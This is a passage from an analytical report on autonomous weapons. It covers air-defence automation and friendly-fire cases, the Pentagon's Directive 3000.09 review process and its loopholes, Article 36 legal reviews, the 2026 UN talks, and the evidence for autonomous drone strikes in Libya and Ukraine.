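### Why the Army and Navy used similar machines differently

The CSET study argues that training and doctrine explain much of the difference. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, even when the system could do it alone, and the Navy teaches them that equipment fails.

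The comparison is useful but slightly oversimplified. An Aegis crew can switch on individual rules for identifying objects, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The Navy wasn't always more cautious, either, and a crew following a 1991 training manual quoted in the study might also have fired at the Tornado. The manual tells sailors to get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact, but to assume it is an enemy if time is short.

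There have also been far too few accidents to tell which approach is safer. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an enemy missile. Both aviators survived.

The Army seems to have concluded that the Navy was right about staffing. After 2003, it tested a larger command post, similar to the one on an Aegis cruiser, because a two-person crew in a van no longer seemed enough.

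### The cost of holding fire

The case for automatic defence is that people can also die when a defensive weapon fires too late or not at all. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles, and 37 sailors died. The ship had a Phalanx, an automatic gun designed to shoot down incoming missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A 1992 GAO report quoted by the AI Incident Database attributed the failure to a tracking error that grew the longer the system ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one tenth as a binary number that was slightly too small. After 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong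 place. A test that left a Patriot switched on for four days would have exposed the error.

The Patriot defence worked much better in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were predicted to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

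A simple calculation shows when firing makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that an object really is a missile, *M* the number of people it would kill if the crew holds fire, and *F* the number who die if the crew shoots at a harmless aircraft. If a shot always stops a missile, firing saves lives on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

p > F / (F + M)

If the missile would kill 37 people and the aircraft might be a jet carrying two people, the crew should fire when *p* is above about 5%. If the aircraft might be an airliner carrying 290 people, they should fire only when *p* is above about 89%. An automatic setting that is sensible in an empty ocean can therefore be reckless beneath an air corridor.

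More recent evidence comes from the Red Sea, where US warships shot down large numbers of Houthi missiles and drones between late 2023 and early 2025. No Houthi missile or drone hit a US warship in that period. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* fired its Phalanx at a cruise missile that had come within about a mile, or roughly six seconds of flight. The public record rarely shows which mode a crew was using, so these successes are clearer evidence that the weapons work than that automatic firing works.

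### Guns and interceptors against drones

Cheap attack drones have created a new demand for automatic defence because of their numbers rather than their speed. A Shahed, the propeller-driven drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 50 metres per second and needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres. A crew has plenty of time to deal with one, but if 100 arrive within ten minutes, it has an average of six seconds for each.

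Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret announced in 2025, uses software to find, track and shoot at drones. Its backers claim that a prototype shot down several Shaheds, but that doesn't show whether it also fired at anything else. Bullfrog, an American turret, can aim itself at small drones, but its maker leaves the decision to shoot to a person. Other defences send up a drone to hit the attacker. An operator usually launches this interceptor, and software may steer it during the final approach.

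The old reasons for trusting automatic defence apply less well here. A small drone can look like a bird or a friendly drone on radar, and troops on both sides now fly thousands of drones. The guns often stand near towns, where bullets that miss can land. When the US moved Phalanx ashore in Iraq, it dealt with this by firing shells that destroy themselves in the air, but that fix doesn't work for an ordinary machine gun.

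On the other hand, shooting down a friendly drone kills nobody on board. If only drones are in range, *F* in the formula above is close to zero, so a crew can reasonably fire at very doubtful targets. This no longer holds when a crewed helicopter comes into range.

### Why this record says little about attacking people on the ground

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot with Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts for radars, as systems that have had autonomous functions for decades. This is correct about what the systems can do, but the record of the defensive ones is not evidence that offensive weapons are safe.

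A defensive system can recognize a ballistic missile by its speed and path, but these can't distinguish a tank from a bus or a soldier from a farmer. Civilians also live where armies fight, and those travelling by air are sometimes within range of air defences. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines two more airliners that crews shot down, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

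Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, even though the enemy's missiles looked and moved very differently from jets, which should have made them easier to tell apart. With so few engagements, the long-run share that would hit friendly aircraft could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, but even 2% would be alarming for a weapon that fires often in a crowded area.

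The evidence about supervision applies better to offensive weapons, because it concerns how people behave. Trained crews with about a minute to think failed to catch errors, which is consistent with laboratory results on automation bias. If the safety case for an offensive weapon depends on an operator stopping a bad attack, it would need stronger evidence that the operator can do so than a stop button and a training certificate.

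The strongest argument for letting a defensive weapon fire by itself is lack of time, but this applies much less to attack. A ship under attack may lose its crew within seconds if it holds fire. When a drone holds fire because a vehicle may not be a valid target, it usually loses one chance to hit it, although the delay could still harm troops whom the vehicle is attacking.

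## Approval of weapons that select their own targets

Many missile defences that can fire by themselves don't need special approval from the Pentagon's leaders. An attack drone that picks its own targets needs that approval twice under Directive 3000.09. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree before troops use the drone in combat. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

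### Which weapons need the approval

The directive doesn't apply at all to cyberweapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided bombs, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Among the weapons it does cover, the Department of Defense exempts four kinds from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
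- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only equipment
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal force without a projectile or blast, such as jamming, against equipment

The third exemption wasn't in the 2012 version. It is harder to justify than the second, because if an uncrewed boat holds fire for too long, the Navy usually loses the boat but no sailors.

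A gun that shoots at people approaching a base needs the review even if somebody supervises it, because the exemptions for automatic defence cover only weapons that target equipment. But the directive doesn't forbid weapons that select people as targets, and the military can field one if the officials approve it.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle wouldn't start choosing its own targets if it lost its radio link. The 2023 version leaves this rule out. The change may make little difference, because a drone meant to choose targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous and need the review. But that definition depends on what the drone's users intend, whereas the old rule limited what the drone could do.

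Each service has to submit its own weapons for review. The directive calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A working group from seven Pentagon offices can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service asks. A service that mistakenly considered its drone semi-autonomous might never submit it to the senior officials.

### A loitering munition at the two reviews

Imagine the US Army wants a loitering munition to destroy rocket launchers. In the first design, an operator watches the munition's video and picks which launcher to attack. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, so the Army can develop it under the normal rules for testing and buying equipment.

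Then the enemy starts jamming the video link. The Army asks for a second mode, in which the munition searches a square ten kilometres wide for up to 40 minutes and attacks the first launcher it recognises. No exemption applies, because the munition carries explosives and isn't defending anything. Keeping the first mode doesn't exempt it either, because the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

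The first review comes fairly late. For a smaller programme, formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so the Army could already have built and flown prototypes. The officials would then work through one list before development and another before fielding:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The Army has demonstrated this with the actual controls, tactics and training |
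| Limits on an attack | The munition keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and developers have shown that they can reprogram the software quickly |
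| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and understandable controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles for AI | The planned use follows them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The item on non-targets covers the planned use as well as the design, which is sensible. Suppose the munition recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers. If it is equally likely to come across any vehicle first, the risk depends heavily on where the Army sends it:

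| Search area | Launchers | Trucks | Chance that it attacks a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 5 | 10 | about 2% |
| Farmland | 5 | 200 | about 31% |
| City | 5 | 2,000 | about 82% |

The directive sets no limit on this chance, though it requires the under secretary for research to oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Officials must reduce the risk of failure to "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fires would be safe but useless. They therefore have to decide for themselves whether 2% is acceptable.

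They would probably have to decide with little evidence. If the Army flew the munition 29 times over a realistic mix of vehicles and it never attacked a truck, the tests would rule out only error rates above 1 in 10, at 95% confidence.

### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The Service adds that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually.

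A commander could probably meet this requirement by studying the desert, checking that few civilian trucks cross it and launching the munition to fly for 40 minutes. She would never see the launcher it attacked, and nobody would have to approve the target or watch the attack. The Pentagon's AI principles require a way to deactivate a system that acts in unintended ways, but jamming could stop an operator from deactivating it.

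Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't use that phrase, and much of it covers how to approve weapons that select targets without an operator. The official may have been describing current practice, which the directive doesn't require.

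There is a good case for a flexible standard, because a ship's crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile can't exercise judgment in the same way as a planner with an afternoon. But such a standard is hard to fail. If a developer claims that a commander's decision to launch is enough human judgment, the directive contains no measurement that a tester could use to disprove the claim.

Requiring a person to approve every target wouldn't necessarily be better. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, who told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." The commander who studies the desert for an hour may exercise more judgment than an operator who approves a blurry picture in ten seconds.

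### Changes and waivers

After a change, the directive requires retesting that identifies any new "operating states". The munition's states might be search, track, attack and abort. An update that lets it go straight from search to attack would change the permitted order of states, and DOT&E could demand a new operational test of the whole weapon.

A modified version must also go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Adapting the desert munition for a city should easily meet that test. Smaller changes are harder to judge. If the enemy disguises its launchers as trucks and the developers retrain the recogniser in response, both the algorithm and the countermeasures have changed. But the directive doesn't define how much change is "substantial", and the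 Army would have an obvious incentive to call this one minor.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The directive doesn't define the term or limit how long a waiver lasts. The 2012 version stated that a waiver couldn't remove the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that sentence but still requires legal reviews elsewhere, and its general testing rules are outside the section that a waiver covers. A weapon covered by a waiver therefore still formally needs legal review and testing, but no senior official outside the service has to confirm that the results are good enough.

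### How many weapons have gone through

Little is public about these reviews. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch and Breaking Defense. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the services may have kept their weapons within the exemptions. The second explanation is plausible because, according to Just Security, doctrine alone can keep a weapon that is able to select its own targets in the semi-autonomous category.

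No later count is public. DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous weapons, but officials declined to discuss specific systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the US was developing or had developed fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Congress should know more. Three recent defence laws require the Pentagon to tell its defence committees about:

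- Any change to the directive, within 30 days, with the reasons for it (2024 law)
- The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, in a yearly report until the end of 2029 (2025 law)
- Any waiver of the directive (2026 law)

The yearly report must list the weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver, and those they are still reviewing, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws run by Georgetown University researchers. The report can include a classified annex. Waiver notices are due within 30 days and must include the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to an AGORA summary that a second editor hasn't yet checked.

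These duties could let a committee notice if the list of approved weapons stayed empty while the services bought thousands of drones that can find their own targets. But a weapon that a service treats as semi-autonomous needs neither an approval nor a waiver, so it might not appear in the report. Publishing the number of approvals and waivers, without naming the weapons, would tell an enemy very little, and the public would at least know whether anyone uses the procedure.

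### The overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue a new version of the directive. On 16 September, Military Times still treated the 2023 directive as the current rule. By early December, no new version was public and no reliable report had described one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or issued a new version without releasing it. If it changed the directive, the committees in Congress should have received a notice, but the notice doesn't have to be public.

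The memorandum gives little detail about what should change. The White House wants the directive to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to follow a wider policy that includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum doesn't mention the senior reviews, so they could survive intact or disappear. It also requires a yearly review of the directive, which previously went just over ten years between major revisions.

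Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary in June to ask what the update would contain, and told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried because he expected the military to care whether its weapons are reliable. He still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

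The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would legally require the Pentagon to review and verify autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the yearly defence bill would put some of the testing rules in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving these weapons. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't explain the phrase any better than the directive does. A Senate panel had approved rules on autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress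 to include such limits in the final bill.

A law would be harder to weaken than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

### Legal review under Article 36

Most countries have a separate duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A member that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US never ratified the protocol but requires similar reviews under its own policy.

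Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish the results of their reviews. Only a minority of member states are known to have a formal review procedure. Lawyers generally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright (as with poison gas), whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

The lawyers can answer the last question for a rifle by visiting a firing range, since the bullet goes where the barrel points in both Norway and Iraq. The imaginary munition is harder to assess because, with the same hardware and software, it attacks a truck about 2% of the time in the desert and 82% of the time in the city. Its recogniser learned from data, so the lawyers can't work out these figures by reading the code. They need tests from each kind of place where troops might use the munition.

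One solution is to approve the munition only for use in the desert. That works as long as the developers do not change the recogniser. If they retrain it every month, each update could change the error rates that the lawyers relied on, and states have not agreed how large a change requires a new review. Reviewing every update would be slow, but if the lawyers review only the first version, their approval will eventually apply to software that nobody uses any more.

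Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. He also warned that it can be hard to determine afterwards why a complex system made a particular recommendation. Lawyers who review such a weapon may therefore learn how often it made mistakes in testing but not what would cause future mistakes.

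The accuracy of an ordinary bomb also depends on the conditions, and legal reviews have always concentrated on a weapon's expected use. But engineers know how wind moves a falling bomb and can predict its path in conditions they haven't tested, while they can't reliably predict how a recogniser will perform in such conditions.

Even a perfect review can't settle years in advance whether a particular attack would do excessive harm to civilians, because that depends on who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve that day. A commander using the munition has to make this judgment before firing it, for every launcher it might find in the next 40 minutes.

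The Pentagon wants some of these reviews to go faster. In a September 2026 memo, the defense secretary said lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). He issued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer, but for an interceptor that recognises its own targets, much depends on whether the "necessary information" includes test results from the places where it will operate.

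### Britain, NATO and China

Britain has joined the protocol, and Ministry of Defence lawyers carry out its Article 36 reviews. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. Britain has not published a two-stage review specifically for autonomous weapons. It relies on its general rules for military AI, JSP 936, under which the riskiest projects can go to ministers. The imaginary munition would probably reach a senior official in either country, in the US because it is autonomous and in Britain depending on how risky the project team judged it to be.

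Each NATO member, rather than the alliance, decides which weapons its own forces may use, so two allies could bring the same munition to a joint operation after very different reviews. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits the allies to six principles, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO also set up a board to turn the principles into practical standards.

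China has also joined the protocol but hasn't published a comparable approval procedure, so outsiders can't tell who would approve the munition or what evidence they would require. China's clearest statement is a 2022 paper for the UN talks, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. The imaginary munition could avoid the label by accepting a radio command to abort, so China could support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and still build it.

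In 2023 the Harvard Human Rights Clinic listed both Britain and China among the countries that had consistently resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed such a treaty since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus, so one country can block them.

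The members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want such weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

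Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, with hours of argument over a few words.

The resulting compromise gives the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is a step forward because earlier talks had no mandate to produce one, but it falls well short of the finished treaty the UN secretary-general wanted by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Backing that call doesn't necessarily mean a state wants binding rules under this convention.

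### The case for binding limits, and the replies

The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its main argument is that whoever activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where, and so can't make sure the attack is lawful.

The US replies that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that automation can make attacks more accurate. The second claim may well be true for some targets. A munition that recognises a launcher, for example, could do less harm than shelling the whole field. But accuracy depends on the weapon and where it is used, and the US hasn't published the error rates that would support its claim.

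The UN human rights office raised a second concern, accountability, before the conference. The Pentagon answers that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. But punishing a commander makes little sense if she followed the approved procedure and couldn't have predicted the mistake. A treaty could help by requiring limits on area, time and targets, so that a commander would at least know the worst the weapon could do.

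American officials have also said that competitors could force the US to build these weapons. I think the strongest objection to a treaty is that a country that kept to it would be at a disadvantage if its enemies cheated. Cheating would be easy to hide, because the difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous drone can be a software setting.

Supporters can reply that some limits are easier to check. An inspector may not be able to tell who chose a target, but investigators can sometimes establish that a weapon struck people in the open or flew for six hours instead of 40 minutes. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, though it was easier to accept because few armies badly wanted those lasers, while many want autonomous drones.

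Since 2018 the US has preferred voluntary commitments. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed its declaration on responsible military AI. Such a declaration can spread good practice, but it is not legally binding.

If the talks fail again in 2028, supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, where no country could veto it. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the US, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty.

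## Autonomous attack in war

Armies had weapons that pick their own targets long before the Pentagon wrote rules for them. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar that matches its settings. The crew chooses the area and the type of radar to attack, but not the individual radar. Just Security calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

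A radar is about the easiest target to describe to a machine. It has to broadcast to work, and a few numbers, such as its frequency and pulses per second, describe its signal. A weapon that attacks only signals between 3.00 and 3.05 gigahertz with 900 to 1,100 pulses per second would not attack a weather radar at 5.6 gigahertz, whatever the time of day or the angle. A truck is harder to describe because it looks different from the front, from the side and under netting. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target while wearing the same uniform.

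Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that older weapons like the Harpy behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. But a Harpy can still mistake a civilian radar for a target if the signal is similar, and it can't tell from the signal whether civilians live nearby. The enemy can also switch the radar off or set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy.

### How jamming led to terminal guidance

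Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who watches their video and steers by radio. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a circle of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 12 seconds to cross 300 metres, and its pilot loses contact with it during that time, when aim matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

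Even a working link has a delay of two or three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck doing 54 kilometres per hour moves 30 to 45 metres in that time, so the pilot aims at a place the truck has already left.

The answer was terminal guidance, in which software flies the last part of the attack on a target that the pilot has chosen. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, an attack works like this:

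1. Before the mission, the crew enters a PIN code. An enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting without the code.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area, watching the video and a reading that shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
3. If jamming gets bad on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
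4. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
5. The software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

The hardware is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a drone module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target in the camera image, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

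A drone used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) gives the example of a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 but still hit what was probably a Russian tank.

Software can follow a target without identifying it. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as an armoured vehicle or anything else. If the pilot locks on to a bus by mistake, the drone will hit the bus. A tracker like this could also switch from a tank to a car that drives in front of it, when it is too late for the pilot to intervene.

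### How often the drones hit

The best-known figures come from CSIS's interviews in Ukraine. The last column shows the calculated average number of drones a unit would need for each success.

| Drone | Claimed success rate | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Small piloted drone, most missions | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Small piloted drone, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Drone with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1–2 |

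CSIS also reports that units often need one or two of the newer drones per target, down from eight or nine, which fits these rates. But CSIS doesn't give the number of launches behind the figures, and many of the people it interviewed make the drones. A "success" also only means a hit within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a tank with a damaged track might count. The improvement over the best pilots is roughly a factor of two, which is large, but much smaller than in the headline comparison. The software seems to help unskilled pilots most, and CSIS says they can learn to use it in a day or less.

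Other evidence on whether drones can hit moving targets is mixed. CSIS describes VGI-9 as able to hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't hit moving trucks yet. Ukraine's defence ministry has since set a harder test. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reported that in September 2026 each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

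The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. The increase could be due to better software or to the use of ten times as many drones. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%. Eighteen months later, Salon still described such drones as a small percentage of the total, though nobody outside the two armies has reliable numbers.

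### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields is harder to classify, because operators selected the target groups but the drones' software could prioritise targets. If an operator selected a row of parked bombers and the software chose which one to attack, the Pentagon would probably still call that semi-autonomous, because a person had picked the specific group.

If the link had failed before the operator selected a target, and the drone had then searched the airfield for something shaped like a bomber, its attack would have been autonomous. Just Security doesn't report any such case, so Spiderweb is weak evidence that Ukraine let software choose targets.

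Parked bombers would also be an easy test for a recogniser, because they are huge, come in a few known shapes, and don't usually have civilians among them. A recogniser that did well on them could still do very badly with targets on a road.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported claim of an autonomous attack with modern AI came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. It reported that in 2020, as forces allied with the Libyan government pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and attacked the convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said these weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability and needed no data link to the operator.

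The word "or" makes this claim much weaker than the headlines about it. The passage doesn't identify a single strike by a Kargu-2, let alone one in which the software picked the target. The lack of a data link doesn't show that the software did so either, because a drone with terminal guidance also works without a link once its pilot has locked on. "Find" suggests that the weapon could locate targets without a pilot, but the panel doesn't explain how it knew what the weapon was programmed to do.

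The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel also did not say a Kargu-2 killed anyone. A press account reprinted in a casebook by the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, but the panel used those words about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously and insisted that an operator carries out the strike, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning "to select and engage targets". Both statements are weak evidence, because a company has a reason to exaggerate its product's autonomy before a sale and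 to play it down after a scandal. Kargu-2 may have chosen a target in Libya, but nobody has shown that it did.

The panel's list of weapons sent to the government side also includes a Harpy, which received almost no attention. If anyone used it as designed in that war, that use is more likely to have been an autonomous attack than the Kargu-2's.

### Russia's V2U

The evidence for the V2U is better, because Ukraine has recovered wreckage. The V2U is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the weapon's first known combat use to February 2025. By May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has examined several.

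Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia computer module inside the drone that was powerful enough to run image-recognition software, and a drive that could store pictures of the terrain for navigation. The agency concluded that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. But it also found a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which could let a pilot watch the drone's video and steer it.

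Because of that modem, it is unclear whether V2Us chose their own targets in an attack in May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones approached the village of Velykyi Burluk, apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and attacked. Their wings were painted different colours, which may have helped them recognise one another. CSIS treats the attack as autonomous target selection by a group. But Beskrestnov inferred what the software did from how the drones flew, and V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems, so a pilot might have picked the targets.

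Stronger evidence came later, from V2Us recovered in October and November 2025. CSIS reports that they had no modem or any other way to communicate with an operator, so nobody could have steered them or approved their targets after launch. In theory, they could have flown to fixed coordinates and crashed there like a primitive cruise missile, but then the recogniser would have served little purpose. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, which seems about right. The best proof would be a recorded attack on something that moved into the area after launch.

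Flight paths can also mislead in the other direction. ZALA Aero, the maker of Russia's Lancet drone, says it has hit fast naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone missed a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators described the wreckage to the New York Times, whose investigation Hindustan Times summarises. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. The files on the drone's computer weren't encrypted, so specialists could read the code that specified what it was trained to attack. They think it was aiming for propane tanks.

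Accounts disagree on how autonomous this attack was. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the drone as fully autonomous. Salon considers the attack less autonomous than the V2U's, since people had selected the petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it.

Whether the software picked the target depends on what the Russian operators meant to attack. If they meant to destroy that petrol station, the software picked only an aim point, as a missile might pick the engine of a ship. If they sent the drone to a neighbourhood to attack whatever looked like a propane tank, the software picked the target. Ukraine apparently has what it needs to try one way of finding out, which is to run the recovered software on video of other streets and see whether it targets a tank behind a restaurant.

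Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. CSIS had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties, so the claim that these were the first depends heavily on what counts as "documented". The investigators work for a country at war with Russia, though physical wreckage is harder to misrepresent than an anecdote. The deaths provide little evidence about the recogniser, because the drone killed people by missing its target.

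### Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine may have carried out the first autonomous attack. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, told New Scientist that drones had found and attacked people without an operator in a trial about two years earlier, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe (2026). This is the most direct claim of such an attack, since he says the drones selected their targets and people may have died, but it rests on the word of one drone developer.

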